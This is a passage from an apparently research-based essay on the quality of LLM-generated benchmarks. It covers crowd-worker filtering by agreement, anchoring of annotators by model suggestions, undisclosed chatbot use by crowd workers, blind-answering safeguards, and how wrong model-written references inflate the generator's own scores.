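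Zhang and colleagues applied MACE to their 276 unselected workers. A competence cut-off of 0.5 raised alpha from 0.080 to 0.380, and a cut-off of 0.7 raised it to 0.754, well above the 0.534 of the workers who had passed the test and trial. But the stricter cut-off kept only 7.6% of the workers. Those who remained covered 18 of the 30 batches, averaging 1.2 workers per batch, so few ratings had a second one to compare with. In the comparison with experts, the workers left after MACE filtering scored 0.10, no clear improvement on the other groups.

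### Removing workers until the rest agree

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used agreement to decide when to stop removing workers. Their dataset tests whether models can tell how long a Twitter user will stay in the city tagged in their tweet: up to a day, up to 30 days, or longer. About 2,500 crowd workers took part, with five judging each tweet. For each batch of tweets, Yu and colleagues calculated MACE scores, discarded all judgements from the lowest-scoring worker and recalculated alpha, repeating this until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 of its five judgements.

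An alpha of 0.68 would normally be evidence that the workers understood the question in the same way. It is much weaker evidence when the researchers kept removing people until alpha was high enough. This rule, like the one Wiegreffe and colleagues used, can also remove a careful worker. Suppose three workers judge ten candidate answers. A and B go by fluency, while C checks the facts:

| Type of answer | Number | A and B | C |
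|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and correct | 4 | Accept | Accept |
| Fluent but wrong | 3 | Accept | Reject |
| Clumsy and wrong | 3 | Reject | Reject |

Alpha is 0.597, just under the target, so one worker must be removed. C has the lowest competence score because A and B always agree, and removing C raises alpha to 1. If the benchmark requires a unanimous vote, C would have kept out all three fluent but wrong answers. Without C they pass, so three of the seven accepted reference answers are wrong.

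Something similar may have happened with the tweets. Yu and colleagues also collected labels from several language models, and the workers' combined label matched the models' combined label for 36% of tweets. If the two sets of labels had been paired at random, they would have matched about 46% of the time. Yu and colleagues classified about 700 of the disagreements by cause. They sided with the models 269 times and with the workers 28 times, and discarded the rest as unclear.

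In 266 of the cases where they sided with the models, they explained that the workers had judged how long the tweet's author would stay at a particular place instead of in the city. One tweet, for example, was about buying supplies for a children's event at a local church. The workers labeled it "up to a day", which makes sense for a visit to the church but not for someone who probably lives in the town. Removing the workers who disagree most can't correct a misreading that many workers share.

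The workers' combined labels had an F1 of only 0.37 against the final labels, while the best model reached 0.86. The final labels came partly from language models, so the workers' score isn't an independent measure of their accuracy. Still, the workers' labels differed greatly from the ones the researchers finally chose, despite an alpha of 0.68.

Researchers who remove workers can make their agreement figures more informative by also reporting alpha before any removals. They can also use some of the items to choose whom to remove and then measure agreement on the rest, which would show whether the remaining workers really agree more.

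### Scoring annotators against a language model

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to check its annotators. These were more than 40 students, not crowd workers, whose tasks included linking phrases in car adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue. The researchers first tested whether the model was good enough to serve as a reference. Its kappa with the students was 0.682, compared with 0.641 between students. The second figure comes from only 108 tasks that more than one student had done, and the researchers concluded only that the model was as reliable as one more human annotator.

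The model then redid all 5,440 records, and Ventirozos and colleagues compared each of the 44 annotator accounts with it. They had decided in advance to flag an account only if it had low agreement with both the model and other annotators. Too few tasks had more than one annotator for the second comparison, so they flagged no accounts under this rule. They then removed two accounts because of low agreement with the model alone (kappas of 0.03 and 0.23).

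Both removals look justified. The researchers read all 30 affected records and found that the annotators had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. But once annotators were no longer compared with other people, one who was right where the model was wrong could also look unreliable. Only the manual review protected such an annotator, and reviewing every affected record is much harder when there are thousands.

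Ventirozos and colleagues replaced the 30 records with the model's answers. Agreement between the human labels and the model necessarily rose, from 0.687 to 0.693, because some of the labels came from the model. Agreement between the students didn't change. The replaced records made up only about 0.6% of the total, so the effect on this dataset is small. If researchers replaced a large share of labels this way, the model's mistakes would enter the dataset, and comparing the labels with the same model would not reveal them.

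### What a small pool does to a benchmark

One of critics' two main concerns about small, selected pools is that the researchers usually write the qualification test, so it can select people who think as they do. Suppose a test has five questions on which competent people reasonably differ, and applicants must match the researchers on all five. A fifth of applicants share the researchers' outlook and always match, while the others match on each question half the time. All of the first group pass, but only one in 32 of the others do. People with the researchers' outlook then make up 89% of the pool, compared with 20% of applicants. They will agree with one another and with the researchers, and both rates of agreement will look like evidence of quality.

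A few people's habits can also shape the whole dataset. One MARS task had 120,000 items with five votes each and 24 selected workers, an average of 25,000 votes per worker. In a pool of four, with three workers judging each item, each worker sees three-quarters of the items. If one of them rejects every informally worded answer, and an answer needs all three votes to stay, that worker removes three-quarters of the informal answers. In a pool of 100 who share the work equally, the same worker would remove only 3%.

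In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three datasets in which a small number of workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when their input identified who had written each example, and they often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant recommended using different annotators for training and test data. Workers who only accept or reject answers leave less of their own style in a dataset than workers who write them, but their habits can still determine which answers are kept.

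The main reply is that unselected crowds are worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly a third of experienced workers failed a simple attention check, and the alpha of 0.080 among untested workers means that they agreed little more than they would have by chance. When the researchers divided the untested workers into groups of five and used each group's median rating, alpha rose only to 0.188. Yu and colleagues discarded about 30% of their crowd annotations because the workers had failed basic checks or seemed to be clicking at random.

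Ratings this inconsistent must contain many errors, which is a strong reason to select workers in some way. The case for choosing them by how well they agree is weaker, because no group of workers in Zhang and colleagues' study gave ratings that clearly correlated with the experts'. The MARS results suggest that a small selected pool can produce good labels on a suitable task, but Wang and Song didn't compare it with an unselected pool, so it is unclear how much of the quality came from selection.

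A better test for screening would measure the false acceptance rate directly, using wrong answers that sound convincing but that the researchers can prove wrong from an outside source. This would reduce the influence of the researchers' own opinions, and workers who judge by fluency would fail. The test would need to be longer than most current ones, because a worker who rejects all 20 planted wrong answers in a test could still have a false acceptance rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as for a random sample of reference answers. Researchers can narrow this range by mixing more planted answers into the main job, which would also show whether workers become less careful after passing the test.

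## Whether the annotators judge independently of the model

Annotators judge independently of the model when their verdicts agree with the answer they would have given without seeing the model's. For example, an annotator who would have calculated a total of 42 should reject the model's answer of 41, however neatly the model sets out the sum. A worker can pass a demanding qualification test and still add nothing to the benchmark if they only repeat the model's opinion.

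Seeing an answer can also change a person's mind for good reasons, as when someone who couldn't recall the capital of Australia recognises "Canberra". Seeing the answer is a problem when "Sydney" would have convinced the same person just as easily.

Annotators can lose their independence through anchoring, in which an answer they have already seen biases their judgment toward it. They can also lose it by pasting the question and the candidate answer into a chatbot and submitting its verdict. Either way, the same model influences several annotators, so their mistakes also become correlated with one another.

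### How far suggestions move people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured anchoring in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by showing a model's suggestions to some crowd workers and not to others. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, to read quotes from community discussions. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quote and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

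A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and for the third the labels were already highlighted on the form. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the workers had also assigned:

| Votes needed to assign a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
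|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Raising the threshold from three votes to five increased the relative effect of anchoring, because it lowered the overlap proportionally more in the control group than in the others. The suggestions roughly doubled the overlap when three votes were needed, and multiplied it by between 3.5 and nearly 5 when five were needed. Most of the labels that GPT-4 suggested and all five workers approved would therefore not have won five votes without the suggestion, although they look like some of the best supported in the dataset.

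Agreement statistics mislead for the same reason. Workers who follow the same suggestion agree more with each other as well as with the model. Schroeder and colleagues point out that higher agreement is a good sign only if the model's labels are more accurate than the ones people would choose on their own. In a benchmark, the screening is supposed to test whether they are.

Other routine checks would also have missed the problem. Annotators failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, with no significant difference between groups. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each quote, averaging 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 in the control group, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

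### The effect on the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then treated each group's majority labels as ground truth and graded GPT-4 against them, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes, and the reference gives it to only four of those and to no others. Precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33. If workers who see the model's suggestions accept the label for 16 of the 20 quotes, precision rises to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89, even though the model's labels haven't changed.

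In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The average F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions instead. Workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes in the control group and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, and GPT-4's F1 for that label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. This influence on workers' labels is one source of self-bias, the advantage a model gains on a benchmark it wrote.

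Part of the rise could reflect better labels. A worker choosing among 20 labels may overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind, and the experiment had no independent answer key to show which labels were right. If suggestions only reminded workers of labels they had missed, those who saw Llama's list and those who saw GPT-4's should choose the same labels. Comparing the two groups would therefore help separate reminding from anchoring.

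The effect may be larger or smaller in benchmark screening. Careful readers can disagree about whether a remark shows mistrust, so a suggestion can easily sway them. A suggestion is less likely to sway a worker who checks a sum or a date. The workers in this experiment also chose among short labels, whereas annotators who screen a benchmark read full answers. The reasoning in a full answer can persuade them, but a slip in it can also show them that the answer is wrong. Suggestions can still sway people on questions of fact. In the film quiz that Marcoccia and colleagues ran, people rarely answered correctly after seeing a model's wrong answer.

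### Experts, blind review and objective tasks

Experts can be influenced in the same way. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy specialists to assign topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them. The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, not counting one who was interrupted.

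The change in kappa varied widely between specialists. One specialist's rose from 0.290 to 0.844, while another's rose only from 0.596 to 0.622. Each specialist read one interview with suggestions and a different one without, so differences between the interviews may explain some of this variation. But for all four interviews, the specialist who saw suggestions agreed with GPT-4 more than the one who didn't.

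The specialists had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage. Two of them started from a list of 22 that GPT-4 had written, and they mostly merged or removed entries instead of adding their own. The other two worked from scratch. All four agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list had missed five of them, including "Policing and Surveillance". Again, those who started from the model's list could easily overlook what it had left out.

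Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) found much less anchoring in a smaller study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer*. Two annotators saw DeepSeek-V3's labels while checking which emotions and impressions 40 Polish texts might evoke. They agreed with the model, and with each other, between 70% and 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

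That was a reasonable choice for their purpose, but 40 texts and two people can't rule out a moderate effect. The annotators had also seen how the model labelled texts before they worked without its help. Anchoring can change few labels when a model already labels texts much as people do. A benchmark filter matters most for the candidates on which the model and a careful person would differ, and agreement averaged over all items is weak evidence about those.

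*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a more objective task, in which people checked labels that an AI system had assigned, sometimes wrongly, to tables of emissions data. Annotators who had to correct each label they marked as wrong missed more errors than those who only had to mark it. The tendency was weak, but it is a reason to separate marking from correcting in benchmarks such as FACTS, whose annotators could supply simple corrections. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. Sceptics sometimes changed labels that were right, but they were more accurate overall.

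This variety fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the strength of automation bias, the wider tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Researchers therefore have to measure the anchoring rate for each new screening task.

### Workers who use models themselves

Evidence that crowd workers were using chatbots appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) describes a study in which 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarised medical abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and compared its results with records of what workers had pasted. They estimated that workers had used a model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. The sample was small,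 and the researchers had chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar levels of model use on Prolific. Asking workers directly not to use a model and blocking copy and paste lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 15.8%, but workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept less of the essential information. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of model use admitted to it.

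These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Prolific and Mechanical Turk have since diverged. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text in suspicious ways or admitted to using AI as a probable model user. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts.

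Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide larger and more direct evidence on Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with those users' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

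The researchers could see only ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month, so the study may have missed some AI use. But it included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, who probably use it more than other workers do. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, so they either rarely noticed the assistance or chose not to act on it. They approved all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and were known to have instructions forbidding AI.

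Some submissions may involve no person at all. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study of 13 survey providers. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk as automated, and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from the other 12 providers. The flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because they were of poor quality, and the chatbots that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the tool.

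*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people may also fail such tests, so some of these failures may reflect inattention. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that much of the debate confuses people who get help from a model with programs that complete surveys alone. A program would also need an account with a credible history, and getting one is harder than passing one survey. Two of these researchers have worked for or advised Prolific.

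### Whether this applies to rating tasks

Most of the evidence concerns written answers, and a worker who only has to click "yes" or "no" has less reason to paste anything. But Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT had helped with a choice, a rating or an exact answer in 52.6% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions. The rate for benchmark screening could well be higher, because assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Checking a factual answer also takes more effort than giving an opinion, so a chatbot saves the worker more effort.

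Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that leading chatbots answer easily. Only 67.4% of the suspected model users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers think some of the suspected users answered the written questions with a model and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without reading. In a screening task, such workers would add random votes instead of the model's opinion.

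Researchers would have trouble spotting either kind of worker from ratings alone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44 had noticed model use in their crowdsourced text. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. A rating has no writing style, and speed is an unreliable clue. Xu and Malkin's suspected model users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

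Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that needs only the ratings. They first collect a model's verdicts on the items. Then, among items that received the same verdict from the model, they check whether two workers agree more often when rating the same item than when rating different items.

Suppose a model accepts 100 candidate answers. Workers A and B each reject ten of them, including eight that both reject, so they agree on 96. If each of A's verdicts were compared with B's verdict on a randomly chosen answer, they would agree about 82% of the time. The difference of 14 percentage points shows that A and B are responding to something in the answers that the model's verdict doesn't capture. Worker C copies the model and accepts everything. C agrees with B 90% of the time on both the same answers and random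 ones, so the difference is zero.

The method has worked on simulated cheats who copied a model or answered at random on some items. It is less reliable against workers who form their own opinion and then decide whether to follow the model, which is roughly what an anchored worker does. Catching these workers may require many items with known answers. Two honest workers who share a misconception will still score well.

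The damage depends on how common the practice is. As a bad case, suppose that some judgements come from the generator itself and that it approves everything it wrote. The remaining judgements come from workers who accept 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, as in the earlier worked example. Of 1,000 candidates, 800 are correct, and all three judgements must be favourable:

| Judgements that come from the generator | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong references |
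|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.8% |
| 8% | 9 | 1.3% |
| 33% | 30 | 4.0% |
| 84% | 140 | 15.2% |

If the 1% rate on Prolific applies to screening, model use is a minor problem compared with ordinary mistakes. It would be a serious problem if Mechanical Turk workers used models for rating as often as for writing, but nobody has shown that they do. The risk is also greater with a small pool, because model use is concentrated among a few workers and each worker in the pool judges a large share of the items.

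Using a different company's model wouldn't fully restore independence. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unassisted people.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Researchers can change what annotators see, test them with known errors, or have them answer the questions themselves. These safeguards work differently against anchoring and against workers who consult the generator:

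| Safeguard | Main cost | Against anchoring | Against workers who ask the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide who wrote the answer | Almost none | Little effect | None |
| Show several competing answers | More reading, and plausible alternatives | Exposes automatic approval | None |
| Plant wrong answers | Proof that each is wrong, and extra judgements | Measures how many errors get through | Works only with errors the generator itself makes |
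| Answer before seeing the reference | More time, and people able to answer | Prevents it for the first answer | None without supervision |

Hiding from annotators that a model wrote the answer keeps opinions about AI, like those of the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study, out of their judgement. But anchoring comes mostly from the content of the answer. Schroeder and colleagues' workers followed the suggestions about as readily, and rated them about as helpful, whether or not the list of suggestions mentioned AI.

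Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing workers alternatives might reduce the influence of a single suggested answer, though they did not test this. If three workers approve everything they see, every wrong answer passes a yes-or-no filter. If they instead pick at random from four answers, all three will pick the generator's reference answer only 1.6% of the time. The alternatives have to be plausible, or workers will find the reference answer by elimination. The form also needs a "none of these" option, since one model may have written four versions of the same mistake. This format does not help when workers ask the generator, because they will pick the reference answer.

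Planted wrong answers can expose a worker who relies on a chatbot only if they are real mistakes that the generator made and still approves when asked. If researchers just change a correct total from 42 to 41, that worker will probably catch the error by asking the chatbot, and will look careful. Real mistakes of this kind are hard to find and confirm, which is also why the benchmark needs screening. The estimates for individual workers are rough, but pooling the results gives a more reliable estimate for the screening as a whole.

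The most thorough safeguard is to have people answer the question before they see the reference. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check CAME-Bench, which tests how well AI agents remember long interactions such as planning a trip. A program laid out the events of each interaction, and a language model turned the relevant ones into reference answers. Four volunteers with backgrounds in computer science or AI read the interactions and answered the questions in their own words. Their instructions were to write "cannot be answered" if the text left any doubt. The researchers compared these answers with the references and found 98.25% agreement.

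This check is much stronger evidence than 98% approval would be, because the volunteers could not simply go along with the reference. However, it covered only four of the benchmark's 14 interactions, all from the shortest group. The researchers also knew the reference when they decided whether a differently worded answer matched it, which could have reintroduced some anchoring. A third person who doesn't know which answer is the reference could make that comparison instead.

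Even experts can judge differently after seeing a model's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched from the wrong side of a clinical cut-off to the right side 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The researchers could count these changes because the experts had recorded their first estimates. A benchmark maker who lets annotators revise their answers after seeing the reference should also keep the first version and investigate every change.

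Blind answering gives up the main saving of the method, since people must produce answers instead of recognising them. Langner and colleagues' annotators took about 50% longer to choose labels without help, and writing full answers to hard questions would probably add more time. Some annotators who could recognise a correct answer will also fail to produce it, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look instead of automatic removal. For a large benchmark, blind answering is therefore more practical on a random sample than on every item. It also works only if people answer alone, because an unsupervised worker who types the question into the generator will reproduce the reference, including any mistakes, and the match will look like independent confirmation.

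## Which models a model-written reference favours

Wrong references that get past the annotators are probably the largest source of self-bias. The model that wrote them tends to repeat the same mistakes when it takes the test and gets credit for them, while a better model that avoids those mistakes loses marks.

### How wrong references can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 of them have wrong references. The generator correctly answers 90% of the 950 items with correct references. On the other 50, it repeats its original mistake on 40 and answers ten correctly. A rival model correctly answers 92% of the 950. On the other 50, it answers 45 correctly, happens to match the wrong reference on two, and makes a different mistake on three.

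| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to sound items | 855 | 874 |
| Answers that match a wrong reference | 40 | 2 |
| Correct answers that the benchmark marks wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Score on the benchmark | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| True accuracy | 86.5% | 91.9% |

The rival model is 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the generator but scores 1.9 points lower on the benchmark. Only 5% of the references are wrong, yet they shift the gap by 7.3 points, because one wrong reference can cause the generator's wrong answer to be marked correct and the rival's correct answer to be marked wrong.

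More generally, let w be the share of wrong references, m the share of them that a model matches, and t the share of those questions that it answers correctly. Then:

score − true accuracy = w(m − t)

The generator's score is therefore too high by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 3 points, and the rival's is too low by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.04), or 4.3 points.

The result depends heavily on how often the generator repeats its mistakes. If it repeated only 20 of its 50 mistakes and answered the other 30 questions correctly, it would score 87.5%, just below the rival. It is more likely to repeat a stable misconception than a slip in a calculation. Models from the generator's family tend to make similar errors, so they may share some of its advantage.

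### Measuring self-bias

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding and then take one another's tests. Some models write easier questions than others, so to make scores comparable, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of comparison models on the same benchmark. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own benchmark minus its ratio on a benchmark that people wrote.

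Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and the comparison models average 60%, so its ratio is 1.10. If it scores 60% on the human-written benchmark and the comparison models also average 60%, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10. In this case its own benchmark inflates its score by six percentage points.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The results for individual models are less reliable because the human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are public. A statistical check suggested that two of the models had been trained on the mathematics questions and four on the language questions, which would raise a model's score on the human-written benchmark and hide some of its self-bias. The averages don't have this problem because the seven models also served as the comparison models, so their ratios on the human-written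 benchmark average exactly 1, whatever any of them had memorised.

Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible sources of self-bias separately:

| Possible source | Test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rephrases human-written questions, which keep their human-written answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model writes the questions, and o3-mini rephrases and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
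| Wrong references | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the references | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong references are clearly the largest of the three parts of self-bias, making up 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the parts add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics) and so must overlap.

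The test for the choice of questions called for people to rephrase and answer the questions, but that was impractical on this scale, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the generators, this test also measured part of the effect of wrong references. The result for wrong references doesn't depend on o3-mini, because the correct answers in that test came from the human-written benchmarks. o3-mini also checked the references in the generated mathematics benchmarks and judged 87.7% of them correct. If that is accurate, about one in eight was wrong.

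Self-bias should be common, because Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over any group of models, a model matches its own answers at least as often as it matches an answer from a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose one model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and another does the reverse. Two answers from the same model match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while answers from different models match only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The proof holds whichever answer is correct, so it applies to wrong references too. It doesn't hold for every individual model, since a model whose answers vary can match a more consistent model's answers more often than its own.

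### Combining several generators

To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues have several models write the benchmark together. The models share ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions, and compare their reference answers with the other models' answers before settling on them. In mathematics, these steps lowered the average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the items from several generators brought it down to 0.022.

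Weighting the generators lowered it further, to 0.014. Generators get more weight when their items rank the tested models much as the whole pool does. Like the methods that weight crowd workers by agreement, this can reward a mistake that most of the generators share. Still, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.79 to 0.94 over the whole process.

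Pooling reduces self-bias but makes few more references correct. The share that o3-mini graded as correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Suppose that five generators each write 200 of the 1,000 items in the worked example, and that ten of each generator's references are wrong. A generator that repeats eight of its own ten mistakes and matches 4% of the other 40 wrong references gets about ten undeserved marks, down from 40. A model that wrote none of the items gets two, so its disadvantage falls from 3.8 percentage points to about 0.8. Every model still loses marks for correct answers when the reference is wrong.

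Writing more questions doesn't help in the same way. When the researchers went from 50 to 200 questions per topic, the simple pool's self-bias stayed at about 0.021. A larger test reduces random error, but the added questions carry the same bias towards the model that generated them.

### Self-bias without reference answers

Self-bias can arise even without reference translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages that models handle less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English. Each model then graded all the translations of the texts it had written, without a reference translation. On average, each ranked its own translations first.

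Xu and colleagues compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank it got from the other two. Claude ranked itself 0.55 of a place higher than the others did, GPT-4.1 0.29 and Gemini 0.26. This measure probably overstates each model's self-bias, because the other two also favour themselves and so rank it lower. If all three raised their own rank by the same amount, a third of the measured difference would come from the other models' self-bias.

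When an independent program graded the translations, the differences shrank to 0.09 of a place for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Gemini. So the texts alone still seem to have favoured the models that wrote them, but most of Claude's advantage came from grading its own work. In Bemba and Aymara, the models used narrow, repetitive patterns, and more than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases at least ten times. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did.

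Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at no more than 0.15 of a place. Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern for ordinary chat prompts. Gemini and Claude showed self-bias close to zero in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's self-bias in English was still about 0.2 of a place, almost the same as in Bemba. Wording and choice of questions are therefore probably minor problems for most English benchmarks, and more serious ones for benchmarks in languages the generator writes badly.

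### A benchmark with almost no self-bias

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a method called ATAD. One copy of a model writes a problem, such as a paragraph with one sentence that doesn't fit. A second copy checks that the problem is clear and fair, and a third tries to solve it. If the third copy succeeds, the first writes a harder version. The problem normally enters the benchmark once the third copy fails. Four models each made 700 problems this way, and twelve models attempted all four sets.

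Yoa and colleagues tested for self-bias by subtracting the average accuracy of all other models from that of the generator's model family. The difference was −0.53 percentage points for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, −0.57 for LLaMA and +2.00 for Claude. They conclude that no family has an advantage on its own benchmark.

The index is weak evidence because it mixes self-bias with ability. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that an LLM judge may score its own answers highly because they really are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality before they can call it bias. Similarly, a family with strong models will have a positive index even if its benchmark is fair. The published index values are also hard to reconcile with the main results of the paper that reports them, where the final scores give differences of +13.9 points for GPT, −4.8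 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for LLaMA. Much of the variation in these differences comes from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, that did badly on every benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues' formula accounts better for differences in ability. It gives an average self-bias of about −0.01 when applied to the four generators' final scores, with the same four as comparison models. Yoa and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for the generators themselves, even though their index doesn't establish it.

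One possible explanation is that the model trying to solve the problems is a copy of the generator. If the copy repeats a mistake in the reference, the problem counts as solved and the generator has to replace it. If the copy answers correctly and the reference is wrong, the problem counts as a failure and stays, so this selection works against the generator. But it can't be the main explanation, because the average self-bias was only about +0.01 even on the first versions of the problems, which had not yet gone through the selection.

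How the references are made probably matters more. ATAD's generator usually plants the error that the tested model must find, so it has the answer from the start. Yuan and colleagues' generators had to solve their own mathematics problems, which gave them more chances to write down a mistake and later repeat it. ATAD's examples are also in English, where Xu and colleagues found that a model's wording gave it little advantage. Confirming these explanations would require changing one feature at a time while keeping the same generators and tasks.

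### What crowd screening would change

None of these studies used crowd workers to filter the references, so their figures don't apply directly to screened benchmarks. Wrong references cause the largest part of self-bias, and screening should reduce that part by removing them. Yuan and colleagues' figures for mathematics suggest that removing all wrong references would lower self-bias from 0.103 to between 0.011 and 0.045. The lower figure is the total minus the effect of wrong references, and the upper one is the sum of the other two effects.

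A real filter would probably help less than its error rate suggests, because the mistakes that workers overlook may also be the ones the generator repeats. Suppose that 80 of a generator's wrong answers are careless slips, of which it would repeat a quarter, and 40 are misconceptions, of which it would repeat 90%. Workers catch 90% of the slips but only half of the misconceptions, which sound more convincing:

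| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 28 |
| Wrong answers the generator would repeat | 56 | 20 |
| Share it would repeat | 47% | 71% |

The number of wrong answers falls by 77%, but the number that help the generator falls by only 64%.

Screening can favour the generator even when every reference is correct. Suppose the generator and a rival model can each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 700 in common. A perfect filter keeps the 800 questions that the generator answered correctly and discards the other 200, including the 100 that only the rival can answer. If the generator gives the same answers again, it scores 100%. The rival scores 87.5%, although the two are equally accurate on the original 1,000 questions.

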